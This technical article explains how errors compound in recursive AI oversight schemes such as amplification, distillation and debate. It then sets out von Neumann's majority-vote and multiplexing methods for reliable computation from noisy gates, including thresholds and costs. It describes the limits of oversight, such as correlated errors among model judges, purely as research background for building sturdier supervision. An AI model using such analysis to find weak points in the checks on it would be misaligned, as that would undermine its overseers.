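# Reliability amplification and error thresholds in recursive oversight

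## How errors grow when judgements are combined

Recursive oversight is a family of methods for supervising AI systems on work that no single person can check. Someone who cannot judge the answer to a large question splits it into smaller ones, collects an answer to each (usually from an AI model), and works out the large answer from the small ones. If a smaller question is still too hard, they split it too. Researchers proposed the main versions around 2018 for overseeing systems more capable than the people responsible for them. In all of these methods, an answer built from a thousand judgements has a thousand chances to be wrong, so an error rate that hardly matters in one judgement can make the whole answer worthless. Reliability amplification is a proposed remedy that combines copies of an agent that usually behaves well into an agent that fails less often.

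The process forms a tree. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the task "Write a research report on climate change interventions". One subtask is to list the most promising interventions, which leads to simpler questions, such as how effective it is to reduce food waste. The original task is the root. The leaves are questions simple enough for a person to answer or check directly, and at every point above them someone or something must combine the answers from below.

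Wu and colleagues, then at OpenAI, built such a tree for whole novels. A version of the language model GPT-3 summarised short passages, then summarised batches of those summaries (typically ten to thirteen at a time), and repeated this until one summary covered the book. Human labellers could rate each step without having read the book. The summaries were sensible, and for about 5 per cent of books they were as good as human-written ones, but they often left out important details.

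Capability amplification (or simply amplification) means combining many calls to a weak agent into a slower, more capable one. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), a human expert chooses subquestions, passes each to a copy of the current model, and composes a final answer from the replies.

Distillation means training one fast model to reproduce the behaviour of a slow combined system. In the same scheme, the model learns to predict what the human and copies of the model would answer together. The improved model then serves as the assistant in the next round.

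An overseer is the person or system that checks a model or supplies its training signal. An overseer can have more than one part. For example, *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a human who has access to a model and oversees that same model during training.

A judge is the human or model whose verdict decides the outcome of an oversight protocol. The term is used mostly in debate, where two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. In debate, the debaters answer the subquestions, rather than independent copies doing so.

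Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. Models trained with amplification learned to solve them almost as quickly as models trained in the ordinary way on the correct answers. However, a hand-written algorithm took the place of the human, and the researchers say the experiments don't show whether people can split up interesting real tasks.

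### The arithmetic of naive combination

Write ε for the component error, the probability that one gate, agent or judge gives a wrong output on one use. Suppose that a result needs n calls, that each call fails with probability ε regardless of the others, and that any single failure spoils the result. All n calls succeed with probability (1 − ε)^n, so the result is wrong with probability

1 − (1 − ε)^n.

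At a component error rate of 1 per cent, a result that combines ten calls is wrong 9.6 per cent of the time. With a hundred calls, it is wrong 63.4 per cent of the time. With a thousand, it is wrong 99.996 per cent of the time, so only about one run in 23,000 comes out right. More reliable components allow more calls before errors build up, but they don't prevent the build-up. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, a thousand-call result is still wrong 63 per cent of the time. For that result to be wrong no more than once in a hundred runs, each call can fail only about once in 100,000 times.

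The assumption that any failure spoils the result fits some tasks better than others. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) uses the example of defending a network of servers and routers, where the smallest subtask might be to decide whether one line of a log file is suspicious. A list of all the suspicious lines is wrong if the model misjudges a single line. A summary of a novel can tolerate more errors, since a mistaken detail from chapter three may be left out of the final paragraph. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) points to a partial protection against the spread of errors in systems that call themselves on subtasks. Such a system discards the intermediate reasoning when a subtask returns, so an error in that reasoning can affect neighbouring subtasks only if it affects the returned answer.

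In other respects the formula is too kind, because it ignores mistakes in the combining itself. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, a single-author preprint, includes them. Let every question split into b subquestions, and let the combining step succeed with probability ρ when all its inputs are right. If r(d) is the probability of a correct answer from a tree of depth d, then

r(d) = ρ · r(d − 1)^b.

Aksu works through a tree with three branches at each point, leaves that are right 55 per cent of the time and a combining step that is right 90 per cent of the time. Reliability falls to 15 per cent after one level, 0.3 per cent after two and less than one in ten million after three. A good model would start much higher, but its reliability would decline in the same way, because a tree with b branches at each point and d levels has b^d leaves, and every one of them has to be right.

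Most deployed AI systems seem to run for only a few steps at a time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 68 per cent of which run for at most ten steps before intervention. That figure alone does not show that error growth is the reason. The same paper distinguishes repeated exposure, where more steps mean more opportunities for a failure, from a cascade, where one error influences several later events. The growth formula describes repeated exposure. Cascades are one reason why a single failure near the bottom of a tree can have such a large effect on the result at the top.

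*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) states that dividing a task into s calls creates s possible points of failure instead of one, but that small steps allow errors to be corrected at each step, which one long call does not.

### Error maps, fixed points and thresholds

Recursion repeats one construction, so the error rate at any depth can be worked out from the effect of a single level. An error map is the function that gives the error rate after one level from the error rate before it. For naive combination of ten answers, with a flawless combining step, the map is f(x) = 1 − (1 − x)^10. Starting from 1 per cent, the error rate rises to 9.6 per cent after one level, 63.4 per cent after two and 99.996 per cent after three. These are the same figures as for ten, a hundred and a thousand calls, because one, two and three levels contain ten, a hundred and a thousand leaves.

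Distillation does not prevent this growth in error. Suppose a model learns to copy the ten-call system perfectly, including its failures. It answers in one call, but it is wrong 9.6 per cent of the time, and the next round of amplification starts from that error rate. After three rounds, the distilled model still answers in one call, but its error rate is the same as if the system had made a thousand calls to the original model.

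A fixed point of an error map is a rate that the map leaves unchanged. It is stable if nearby rates move towards it from level to level, which happens when the map's slope there is less than 1, and unstable if they move away, which happens when the slope is greater than 1. The naive map has two fixed points, 0 and 1. Its slope at 0 is 10, so a small error rate grows about tenfold per level at first and eventually approaches 1. A very low starting rate only delays this, and even an error rate of one in a million reaches 63 per cent after six levels.

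Suppose instead that one level consists of five calls, arranged so that the level tolerates one failure but fails if any two calls fail. If the calls fail independently, each with probability x, both calls in a given pair fail with probability x². There are ten pairs, so the level fails with probability at most 10x². Using this upper bound as the map, g(x) = 10x², gives a cautious estimate. Its fixed points are 0, which is now stable, and 10 per cent, which is unstable.

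| Levels applied | Multiplying map 1 − (1 − x)^10, from 1% | Squaring map 10x², from 1% | Squaring map 10x², from 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 12% |
| 1 | 9.6% | 0.1% | 14.4% |
| 2 | 63.4% | 0.001% | 20.7% |
| 3 | 99.996% | 0.0000001% | 43.0% |

Outcomes change sharply around 10 per cent because the fixed point there is unstable, so error rates just below it fall from level to level and rates just above it rise. A threshold is the component error rate below which adding redundancy or levels holds or lowers the final error, and above which it does not. The multiplying map has no threshold above zero. With the squaring map, the threshold is one divided by the constant in front (here 10), so it is above zero for any finite constant.

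A system that only corrected errors would never answer a harder question, so a useful recursion also needs levels that combine answers. If each round first combines ten answers naively, which multiplies a small error by about ten, and then applies the five-call arrangement, the error goes from x to roughly 10(10x)², or 1,000x², and the threshold drops from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

### Component error, input error and the one-half rule

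The map 10x², where x is the error rate on the inputs, applies only if whatever combines the five calls never fails. In a real system, the device or person that reads the five answers also has a component error ε, and the map becomes something like ε + 10x². With ε at 1 per cent, this map has a stable fixed point near 1.1 per cent and an unstable one near 8.9 per cent. If the inputs are wrong less than about 8.9 per cent of the time, the error settles close to 1.1 per cent, though it can never go below 1 per cent. With ε at 3 per cent, there is no fixed point, and the error rate climbs level after level even if the first inputs were perfect. The change between these two cases occurs at ε = 2.5 per cent. This limit on component error is the threshold in the sense just defined, whereas 8.9 per cent is the limit on input error when the component error is 1 per cent.

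People also quote a much higher threshold, one half, which comes from voting. If voters on a yes-or-no question are independent and each is right with probability p above one half, then a majority of n voters errs with probability at most exp(−2n(p − ½)²), which approaches zero as n grows. If p is below one half, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Aksu estimates that voters who are right 55 per cent of the time need about 1,400 votes to bring the error down to one in a thousand. This result covers a single question and assumes that the votes are counted without error. It doesn't show that a deep tree can tolerate components that fail 49 per cent of the time, because in a deep tree the same unreliable components must also count the votes.

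For learned models, ε and x are hard to separate even in principle. A model may become less reliable when its inputs look unlike its training data, whereas a logic gate has the same chance of failing whether its inputs are right or wrong. Wu and colleagues encountered this problem with their book summaries, because the model had to summarise text it had written itself. That text differed from its training data, and the mismatch was worse at higher levels of the tree. They did not measure the effect systematically, but further training on the lowest level generally improved the summaries one level up.

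### Gates, circuits, formulas and independence

The theory of error thresholds began with computing hardware. A gate is a device that computes one output bit from a few input bits, and a circuit is a network of gates. A formula is a circuit in which each gate's output is used only once, so the gates form a tree. *On reliable computation by noisy random Boolean formulas* (Mozeika and Saad, 2012) defines a noisy gate as one that gives the opposite of the correct output with probability ε, whatever its inputs. The last gate in a noisy circuit can fail like any other, so some error in the output is unavoidable. A computation therefore counts as reliable if the probability of a wrong final output stays below one half by a fixed margin, on every input and however large the circuit.

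An oversight tree resembles a formula with a model call or a human judgement at each gate, provided that each subanswer is used only once. Many real systems reuse subanswers, which makes them circuits rather than formulas. Wu and colleagues, for example, gave their model earlier summaries as context for later ones, so one summary could influence several others as well as the level above. Von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, likewise allowed one output to feed several inputs. In a formula, the inputs to a gate come from separate branches, so their errors are independent if the gates fail independently. In a circuit, one early failure can corrupt several inputs of the same later gate.

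Errors are independent when one copy's failure doesn't change the probability that another fails. A common-cause error is one that several copies make because they share its source. An average error rate doesn't distinguish between the two. A model that is wrong 1 per cent of the time might fail at random on one attempt in a hundred at any question, in which case asking again helps. Or it might fail every time on one question in a hundred, and repeating that question returns the same wrong answer.

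The figures above assume that calls fail independently. Without that assumption, the failure rate of a naive combination of n calls can lie anywhere between ε and nε. If ten calls always fail together, the combination fails only 1 per cent of the time instead of 9.6, so shared mistakes make an uncorrected chain safer. But the five-call arrangement relies on two failures being much rarer than one. If all five calls always fail together, its error rate stays at 1 per cent instead of falling to 0.1.

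Proofs about noisy gates commonly assume that errors are independent, as *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* (2007) does throughout. For AI systems, this assumption needs to be justified. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn that shared weights, data and training processes may make the outputs of AIs doing research more correlated than those of human researchers. They also stress that many research judgements have no clear criterion of success, whereas a gate always has one correct output.

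Von Neumann showed that networks of noisy gates can compute reliably if each gate's error rate is small enough, and Paul Christiano has proposed a voting scheme meant to do something similar for AI agents. Whether either approach carries over to oversight depends on how closely the judgements of people and models behave like gates. It is unclear whether there is an error rate below which more recursion makes oversight more reliable.

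## Triplicating a circuit and taking the majority

Von Neumann set out his first method for controlling errors in lectures at the California Institute of Technology in January 1952, which appeared in print in 1956. He began with a circuit that stores a single bit by feeding its output back into its input. Once switched on, it should stay on. But on every cycle its gate fails with probability ε and gives the opposite output. If ρ(s) is the probability that the circuit is still on after s cycles, then

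ρ(s + 1) = (1 − ε)ρ(s) + ε(1 − ρ(s)).

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

ρ(s + 1) − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(ρ(s) − ½),

so the stored bit's advantage over a coin toss shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ε on every cycle. With ε at 1 per cent, the circuit is still on with probability 91 per cent after ten cycles and 57 per cent after a hundred. After a thousand, the probability differs from one half by less than one in a billion.

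With naive combination, where any failure spoils the result, the error rate approaches 1. Here it approaches one half, because a second flip undoes the first. An error rate of one half is worse because the output then carries no information about the stored bit, while an output known to be always wrong can be reversed. Von Neumann therefore described the danger as irrelevant results more than incorrect ones. He also assumed that ε is below one half, because a gate that fails more often than that works better as a gate for the opposite function.

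He also assumed that every gate fails with probability exactly ε, independently of everything else. He thought it more realistic that failures depend on each other and on the state of the network, with ε only as an upper limit on the failure probability, but he chose the simpler assumption for these lectures.

### Two cases for a majority gate

A majority gate takes three bits and outputs the value that at least two of them share. It can be used for computation as well as error correction. Sun (2025) points out in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* that fixing one input at 0 makes it an AND gate, and fixing one input at 1 makes it an OR gate. Together with a NOT gate, these can compute any function of bits.

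Suppose each of the three inputs is wrong with probability at most η. The output can be wrong only if the gate fails or at least one input is wrong, so its error rate is at most ε + 3η. This bound holds even if the input errors are correlated. But it is always larger than η, so it grows with each layer and can't guarantee a low error rate in a deep circuit.

Von Neumann found a much better bound for a special case, in which the input errors are independent and all three inputs should carry the same bit. A single wrong input is then outvoted. The vote goes wrong only if exactly two inputs are wrong, which has probability 3η²(1 − η), or if all three are, which has probability η³. Together these make 3η² − 2η³. The gate can also turn a right vote into a wrong output, or a wrong vote into a right one, so the output is wrong with probability

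f(η) = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

With ε at 1 per cent and η at 5 per cent, the general bound is 16 per cent, while the special case gives 1.7 per cent.

Both conditions matter because voting doesn't help if the inputs always fail together, and there may be no spare copy to outvote an error if the inputs are supposed to differ. For example, a majority gate acts as an AND gate when its third input is fixed at 0. If the other two inputs should be 1 and 0, the correct output is 0. But if the second input flips to 1, the gate outputs 1, even though the other two inputs are correct.

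### Where one sixth comes from

To arrange the special case for a whole circuit, we can build three copies of it, give them the same inputs, and feed their outputs into a majority gate. The copies share no gates, so their errors are independent, and their outputs should agree. If the original circuit is wrong with probability η, the new one is wrong with probability f(η). The new circuit can be triplicated in turn, so f is an error map.

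Its fixed points are the solutions of f(η) = η. One of them is always ½, because the majority of three coin tosses is itself a coin toss. Dividing out this solution leaves the quadratic equation

(1 − 2ε)η² − (1 − 2ε)η + ε = 0,

whose roots are

η = ½(1 ± √((1 − 6ε)/(1 − 2ε))).

We call the smaller root η₀. As ε rises towards 1/6, the expression under the square root falls to zero, and the two roots approach ½ from either side, meeting there at ε = 1/6. Above that value the expression is negative, and ½ is the only fixed point.

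The number has a simple explanation in terms of the advantage over a coin toss, a = ½ − η. One round of voting turns a into

(1 − 2ε)(1.5a − 2a³).

When a is small, the vote multiplies it by 1.5, and the noise in the gate multiplies it by 1 − 2ε, the same factor by which the stored bit decays. Together they increase a only if 1.5(1 − 2ε) is greater than 1, which means that ε must be below 1/6. This limit is specific to votes among three inputs. Sun extends the calculation to any odd number of inputs, and his formula gives a limit of about 23 per cent for five.

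The table follows the map for one gate error on each side of the limit.

| Rounds of triplication | ε = 8%, from 0% | ε = 8%, from 30% | ε = 20%, from 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 30.0% | 0% |
| 1 | 8.0% | 26.1% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 9.5% | 22.2% | 26.2% |
| 3 | 10.1% | 18.6% | 30.2% |
| 5 | 10.5% | 13.5% | 35.4% |
| 10 | 10.7% | 10.8% | 42.1% |
| 20 | 10.7% | 10.7% | 47.4% |

With ε at 8 per cent, any starting error rate below one half settles at 10.7 per cent (von Neumann gives about 10). With ε at 20 per cent, the error rate drifts towards one half even if the original circuit was perfect.

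Below the limit, triplication moves the error rate towards η₀, so a circuit that is already better than η₀ gets worse. For small ε, η₀ is about ε + 3ε², slightly above the error of the last gate, which earlier voting cannot remove. Sun plots the map for ε at 10 per cent, where voting helps only circuits that are wrong between about 15 and 50 per cent of the time. A circuit that is wrong 12 per cent of the time would be wrong 13.2 per cent of the time after triplication.

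The result also depends on using the exact map. Von Neumann gives ε + 3η² as a simpler upper bound on f(η), but the fixed points of that bound disappear at ε = 1/12, half the true threshold.

In an interview for Web of Stories, the physicist Murray Gell-Mann describes an attempt to build a reliable computer from majority-voting units that were right barely more than half the time. Von Neumann visited the project as a consultant, and in his lectures he thanks Gell-Mann for discussions they had in 1951. The fixed points show that three-way votes can't make such a computer reliable if the units that take the votes are equally unreliable.

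### A construction that also computes

Von Neumann called this first argument heuristic because it assumes the special case in which every gate only corrects errors. His rigorous construction adds gates that combine different bits.

It proceeds by induction on the depth μ of the circuit, the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output:

1. Remove the gates that produce the outputs of the circuit. The remainder has depth μ − 1. Assume that a reliable version of this remainder exists, in which each output is wrong with probability at most η.
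2. Build three copies of the reliable version, and feed each set of three matching outputs into a majority gate. These inputs are independent and should agree, so the error rate after the vote is at most f(η).
3. Put the removed gates back and connect them to the voted outputs. Their inputs carry different bits and may share earlier failures, so only the general bound applies, and the error rate rises to at most ε + 3f(η).

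The new circuit is as reliable as the induction requires if

ε + 3f(η) ≤ η.

At a gate error of 0.41 per cent, for example, the condition holds with η at 2 per cent. The vote reduces the error from 2 per cent to 0.53 per cent, and the working gate raises it back to just under 2 per cent. The same cycle repeats at every level, however deep the circuit is.

Working gates greatly reduce the tolerable error. Even with perfect inputs, each voted wire is wrong with probability ε, so a working gate that reads three of them can be wrong with probability up to 4ε. Von Neumann calculated that the condition has a solution below one half only if ε is less than 0.73 per cent. At that limit, the outputs are wrong up to 6 per cent of the time.

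Tan, Ho and Chuang (2023) name the two limits on gate error in *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise*. Correction works below the denoising threshold, and the whole construction works below the computation threshold. For von Neumann's scheme they list 1/6 and about 0.0073, so the first is about 23 times the second.

### Why the smaller limit can move

Von Neumann wrote that the restriction to 0.0073 "has no absolute significance". His proof fails above that error rate, but a different construction may succeed. The simplest change is to vote more than once between working gates. With two rounds of voting, f(f(η)) replaces f(η) in the condition, and the tolerable gate error rises to about 2.4 per cent.

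Hajek and Weller (1991) report in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas* that the limit on ε rises to 9.471 per cent with ever more rounds of voting. Enough voting brings the error on every wire close to η₀, and a working gate then raises it to at most ε + 3η₀. Further voting can bring the error down again as long as it is below one half, and ε + 3η₀ reaches one half when ε is 0.09471.

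The restriction is partly due to the cautious bound on the working gate. When two of its inputs should be 1 and the third 0, an error in the third leaves the majority at 1. At most two of the three inputs can therefore individually spoil the output, so 2f(η) can replace 3f(η) in the condition. This change alone would raise von Neumann's limit from 0.73 per cent to about 1.5 per cent.

None of these changes raises the tolerable gate error above 1/6. At that error rate, a majority gate can't improve on its inputs even when they are independent and should agree, so more voting can't help. That is why von Neumann called this limit essential. His argument covers only majority gates, but Hajek and Weller proved that 1/6 is the exact limit for formulas built from any three-input gates.

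### Correcting and computing

Majority gates reduce error, whereas the gates that do the computation can increase it. Suppose that three inputs are each wrong 40 per cent of the time, independently, and that the gates never fail. If the inputs should agree, their majority is wrong 35.2 per cent of the time. If instead a parity gate computes whether an odd number of them are 1, a single wrong input reverses the answer, and the output is wrong 49.6 per cent of the time. This one step of computation removes almost all of the information, and recovering from it would take many rounds of voting.

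Pippenger (1988), in *Reliable Computation by Formulas in the Presence of Noise*, worked out how many layers of voting von Neumann's method needs with such gates. When ε is small, a layer of parity gates roughly triples the error, while a layer of votes roughly squares it, so several computing layers can run between votes. Hajek and Weller note that at a gate error of 0.1 per cent, reliable computation is possible if about 31 per cent of the layers are voting layers, although the best proven lower bound was only 0.2 per cent. When ε is close to 1/6, each vote corrects very little, so almost every layer must be a voting layer. If ε is below 1/6 by a small amount δ, the share of layers left for computing is roughly 3δ/ln(1/δ), which is about one layer in 150 at a gate error of 15.7 per cent.

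Pippenger similarly contrasts computing with communicating. A noisy channel can carry messages reliably at any error rate below one half. But in the theory of communication, the sender and receiver can do unlimited computation without errors, whereas a noisy circuit must encode and decode with the same unreliable gates.

In recursive oversight, taking a majority vote over repeated answers corrects errors, while the computation consists of combining the answers to different subquestions. If every step combined ten subanswers and any wrong one could make the result wrong, von Neumann's condition would become ε + 10f(η) ≤ η. With one three-way vote on each subanswer, the highest tolerable component error rate would then be about 0.08 per cent, even if all the errors were independent.

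### The cost in gates

Each additional level of depth needs three copies of everything below it, including the votes already there, so a circuit of depth μ grows by a factor of about 3^μ in the number of gates. The factor is 59,049 at depth 10 and about 3.5 billion at depth 20. Von Neumann considered a depth of 160 unremarkable for an ordinary calculation. At that depth the factor is about 2 × 10^76, which he put somewhat above the number of electrons in the universe, and he concluded that the procedure was impractical.

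Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, praised the scheme in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory* (1958) for directly addressing the problem of who will watch the watchman, since unreliable parts also have to count the votes. But he judged it to be "only of logical importance" because it requires so many components, and he noted that it can hold the final error at a certain level but can't make it arbitrarily small. Shannon wrote that the number of components required grows exponentially with the number in the original circuit. Von Neumann's count depends on depth instead, so wide, shallow circuits need far fewer added components than long chains. At depth five, the number of components grows by a factor of only 243.

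Two rounds of voting at each level allow for worse gates but require nine copies instead of three, so the factor becomes 9^μ. At depth 160, raising the tolerable gate error from 0.73 to 2.4 per cent would increase the factor from about 2 × 10^76 to about 5 × 10^152.

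## Bundles of wires and restoring steps

The second method in von Neumann's lectures, which he called multiplexing, avoids the threefold growth that triplication causes at every level. It keeps one large group of wires for each bit and shuffles the group between corrections.

In a multiplexed machine, a bundle of N wires replaces each single wire, and all N wires should carry the same bit. The bundle means yes if at least 93 per cent of its wires are on, and no if at most 7 per cent are on. Anything in between counts as a malfunction. A few failed components can't cause a malfunction, and if components fail independently, the probability that enough of them fail at once to cause one drops quickly as N grows.

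As with triplication, the error on a single wire can't fall below ε, so roughly a fraction ε of the wires in every bundle will be wrong. But a bundle with 1 or 2 per cent of its wires wrong still gives a clear yes or no. It fails to do so only when more than 7 per cent are wrong, and a large enough bundle can make that as unlikely as we like.

### The executive stage and the restoring stage

The executive stage computes with N copies of a gate, each of which takes one wire from every input bundle. Von Neumann illustrated how this stage can increase the share of errors, using majority gates and bundles of five wires. Suppose two input bundles should be on and the third off, so the output should be on. If one wire has failed in each of the "on" bundles, at different positions, two of the five gates receive only one "on" input. The output bundle then has three wires on instead of five. The share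 of wrong wires has doubled from 20 per cent in each "on" bundle to 40 per cent in the output, although every gate worked correctly.

Several executive stages in a row would therefore push bundles into the uncertain zone. To prevent this, von Neumann followed each stage with a restoring step, which does no new work and only brings the error rate back down. He compared it to amplification in electrical circuits, where some vacuum tubes carry out the logic and others only bring the signal back to strength.

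With majority gates, the restoring stage splits each wire of a bundle into three, shuffles the resulting 3N wires, and feeds them in threes into N gates. If a share α of the original wires is on and the gates are perfect, the share after the stage is about

3α² − 2α³.

This is the same formula as for a three-way vote, but it describes a share of wires instead of a probability. It has stable fixed points at 0 and 1 and an unstable one at 0.5, so a bundle less than half on moves towards 0 and one more than half on moves towards 1. One pass reduces an error of 7 per cent to 1.4 per cent.

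Von Neumann did his detailed analysis with NAND gates, which are off only when both inputs are on. They have just two inputs, and NAND gates alone can compute any function of bits. If the stage splits each wire into two and feeds the shuffled wires in pairs into NAND gates, the share of wires that are on becomes 1 − α². This reverses the message, so a second layer has to reverse it back. Together, the two layers give

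1 − (1 − α²)² = 2α² − α⁴.

The dividing point is now (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. A bundle with 55 per cent of its wires on moves towards off, whereas majority gates would move it towards on. This bias matters little, because a working machine keeps its bundles far from the middle. A small fraction e of wrong wires shrinks to about 2e² in a bundle that should be off and about 4e² in one that should be on.

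A restoring stage needs two stable levels. Von Neumann pointed out that a stage with only one would destroy information, because it would pull every bundle to the same level whatever message it carried.

### The limit on component error

Real gates also fail during restoration. If two bundles have shares x and y of their wires on, a layer of NAND gates with component error ε produces a bundle in which the average share is

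ε + (1 − 2ε)(1 − xy).

The worst case for a NAND gate is two input bundles that should both be on but are only 93 per cent on. The output should be off. With ε at 0.5 per cent, von Neumann's formulas give the following averages:

1. After the executive stage, 13.9 per cent of the wires are wrong.
2. After the first restoring layer, which reverses the message, 2.4 per cent are wrong.
3. After the second restoring layer, which reverses it back, 5.2 per cent are wrong.

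The cycle starts with 7 per cent of the wires wrong in each input bundle and ends with fewer than 7 per cent wrong, so it can be repeated to build a machine of any depth.

When ε is 1.07 per cent, von Neumann's limit for NAND gates, the same cycle ends at 7 per cent. Above this limit, the average output is already in the uncertain zone, so adding wires can't help. Von Neumann found that 7 per cent was the most favourable margin for this arrangement, but other arrangements may tolerate worse gates. Han and Jonker (2002), in *A System Architecture Solution for Unreliable Nanoelectronic Devices*, cite a much higher limit that later researchers found for formulas of NAND gates.

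### How large the bundles have to be

Below the limit, the size of the bundle determines how often it malfunctions. The 5.2 per cent in the example is an average, and in a bundle of N wires the actual share varies around it with a standard deviation of about 28/√N percentage points. The gap of 1.8 points between the average and the edge of the uncertain zone is therefore about 0.064√N standard deviations (von Neumann gives 0.062√N), or about two for a thousand wires and more than six for ten thousand.

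Michael Godfrey, who edited a 2010 version of the lectures, found a mistake in the simplified formula printed with von Neumann's table. He recalculated the malfunction probabilities from the preceding formula. Both his figures and von Neumann's are for ε = 0.005.

| Wires per bundle (N) | Malfunction probability, von Neumann | Malfunction probability, Godfrey |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.7 × 10⁻² | 2.98 × 10⁻² |
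| 2,000 | 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 3.08 × 10⁻³ |
| 3,000 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.68 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 5,000 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.10 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.90 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 20,000 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 9.20 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

Von Neumann applied these figures to a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each of which acts once every 5 microseconds on average. If the computer is to run for eight hours between errors, its tubes must act about 1.4 × 10¹³ times, so each multiplexed operation can malfunction with a probability of at most 7 × 10⁻¹⁴. Interpolating in his table, von Neumann found that N had to be about 14,000. Godfrey's correction raises this only to about 14,200. Raising N from 14,000 to 17,500 makes the machine about 1,600 times more reliable.

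Each gate of the original machine becomes 3N gates, because each executive layer has two restoring layers. The computer would need about 105 million tubes instead of 2,500. Von Neumann considered this impractical with the technology of his time, but not necessarily unreasonable for components as small as those of the nervous system.

However, N hardly depends on the size of the task. For a rough model of the human nervous system, in which 10¹³ components each act ten times a second and a serious error occurs only once in 10,000 years, he estimated N at 28,000. The bundles are only twice as large as in the computer, although the number of operations is about two trillion times greater.

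### Why the wires need shuffling

The restoring formulas assume that the wires entering a gate are right or wrong independently, but splitting a wire creates copies that always agree. If all three copies went to the same majority gate, the gate would repeat the original bit even if it was wrong. Permuting the wires after the split sends the copies to different gates. The permutation is fixed in the wiring, but it should mix the wires as thoroughly as a random shuffle would.

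Han and Jonker estimated that with bundles of 100 wires, the probability that fewer than 10 per cent of the output wires are wrong rises from about 0.70 with three layers of gates to 0.99 with seven. Their model drew each gate input at random from the bundle, so it could pick the same wire twice. PRISM's *NAND Multiplexing*, a case study published with a software tool for analysing random processes, notes that a permutation uses every wire exactly once. The two ways of shuffling give noticeably different results for bundles of 20 wires, but the difference shrinks as bundles grow.

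Shuffling is especially important in machines with feedback. Von Neumann considered a NAND gate whose output returns to both of its inputs. The gate switches between on and off at every step, so it can store one bit by being on at either even or odd times. A single failure moves it to the other pattern, where it stays until it fails again. Von Neumann warned that, without shuffling, it is possible that "the machine remembers its mistakes, so to speak" and perpetuates them.

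A bundle of N such gates has the same weakness if every wire returns to the gate it came from. The bundle is then N separate memories, and none of them can correct another. With ε at 0.5 per cent, more than 7 per cent of the gates will on average hold the wrong value after 16 steps, however large N is. If the wires are shuffled, each gate receives signals from other gates, which can correct its errors. More generally, information stored during a computation decays and needs active maintenance (Gács, 1986).

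Von Neumann suggested permuting the wires by numbering them in binary and moving the last digit of each number to the front, but he did not prove that a suitable permutation exists. He conjectured that, with ε at 0.5 per cent, a bundle of about 500 ln(s/η) wires could hold a bit for s steps with a malfunction probability of η. For a million steps and a malfunction probability of one in a million, that is about 14,000 wires.

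Permutations remove only the dependence that comes from the wiring. They don't help against a common-cause error, such as a power surge that makes every gate in a layer fail at once.

Von Neumann also called his assumption of a constant ε "unrealistic". A NAND gate may fail more often when both inputs are on than when only one is. Its error rate may change with its history or surroundings, and may differ from that of the gate next to it.

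Later work on formulas removed part of this difficulty. *Reliable Computation in the Presence of Noise* (Pippenger, 1986) assumes only that each gate works with at least a fixed probability, regardless of the inputs and of which other gates have failed. Error rates can vary between gates and between inputs, as long as they stay below a common limit. The power surge still violates this assumption, because once one gate has failed, the others are certain to fail too.

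### The cost in circuits

Suppose a circuit has L gates and each gate acts once. To keep the overall risk of malfunction constant as the circuit grows, the risk per multiplexed gate must fall in proportion to 1/L. Since that risk falls exponentially with the bundle size N, N only has to grow with the logarithm of L, and the noisy circuit needs on the order of L log L gates.

Pippenger describes von Neumann's argument for this bound as heuristic and credits the rigorous proof to Dobrushin and Ortyukov (1977), in *Upper Bound on the Redundancy of Self-correcting Arrangements of Unreliable Functional Elements*. They assumed that components fail independently of each other and of their inputs, and showed that the error at any one output can be brought close to ε.

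The logarithmic factor is unavoidable for some functions. Dobrushin and Ortyukov's *Lower Bound for the Redundancy of Self-correcting Arrangements of Unreliable Functional Elements* (1977) argued this for the parity function. But Pippenger, Stamoulis and Tsitsiklis found two questionable steps in the proof and published a new proof in *On a Lower Bound for the Redundancy of Reliable Networks with Noisy Gates* (1991).

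Both proofs treat part of each gate's noise as noise on its input wires. Parity is very sensitive to this noise because a single misread input reverses the answer. Suppose that each input wire flips its bit 1 per cent of the time and the rest of the circuit is perfect. With a thousand inputs and one wire per input, the answer is wrong almost half the time. With three wires per input and a majority vote, it is wrong 22 per cent of the time, and with five wires, 1 per cent of the time. But with a million inputs and five wires per input, it is again wrong almost half the time. The number of wires per input has to grow with the logarithm of the number of inputs, n, so a reliable circuit needs on the order of n log n gates. Without noise, n − 1 two-input gates are enough.

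Gács and Gál (1994), in *Lower bounds for the complexity of reliable Boolean circuits with noisy gates*, extended the result to other functions. The sensitivity of a function is the largest number of bits in any single input that would each reverse the output if changed alone. For example, an AND of n bits has sensitivity n, because changing any one bit reverses the output when all of them are 1. A function with sensitivity s needs at least on the order of s log s noisy gates.

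These bounds assume random failures. In *Combinatorial Methods in Boolean Function Complexity*, Gál studied an adversary who chooses which gates fail. No circuit can give the right answer if the adversary destroys its output gate, so she limited the adversary to a small fraction of the gates at each level and accepted wrong answers on some inputs close to those where the function changes value. Under these weaker requirements, she constructed circuits for every function that depends only on how many input bits are 1, using a number of gates proportional to the number of input bits.

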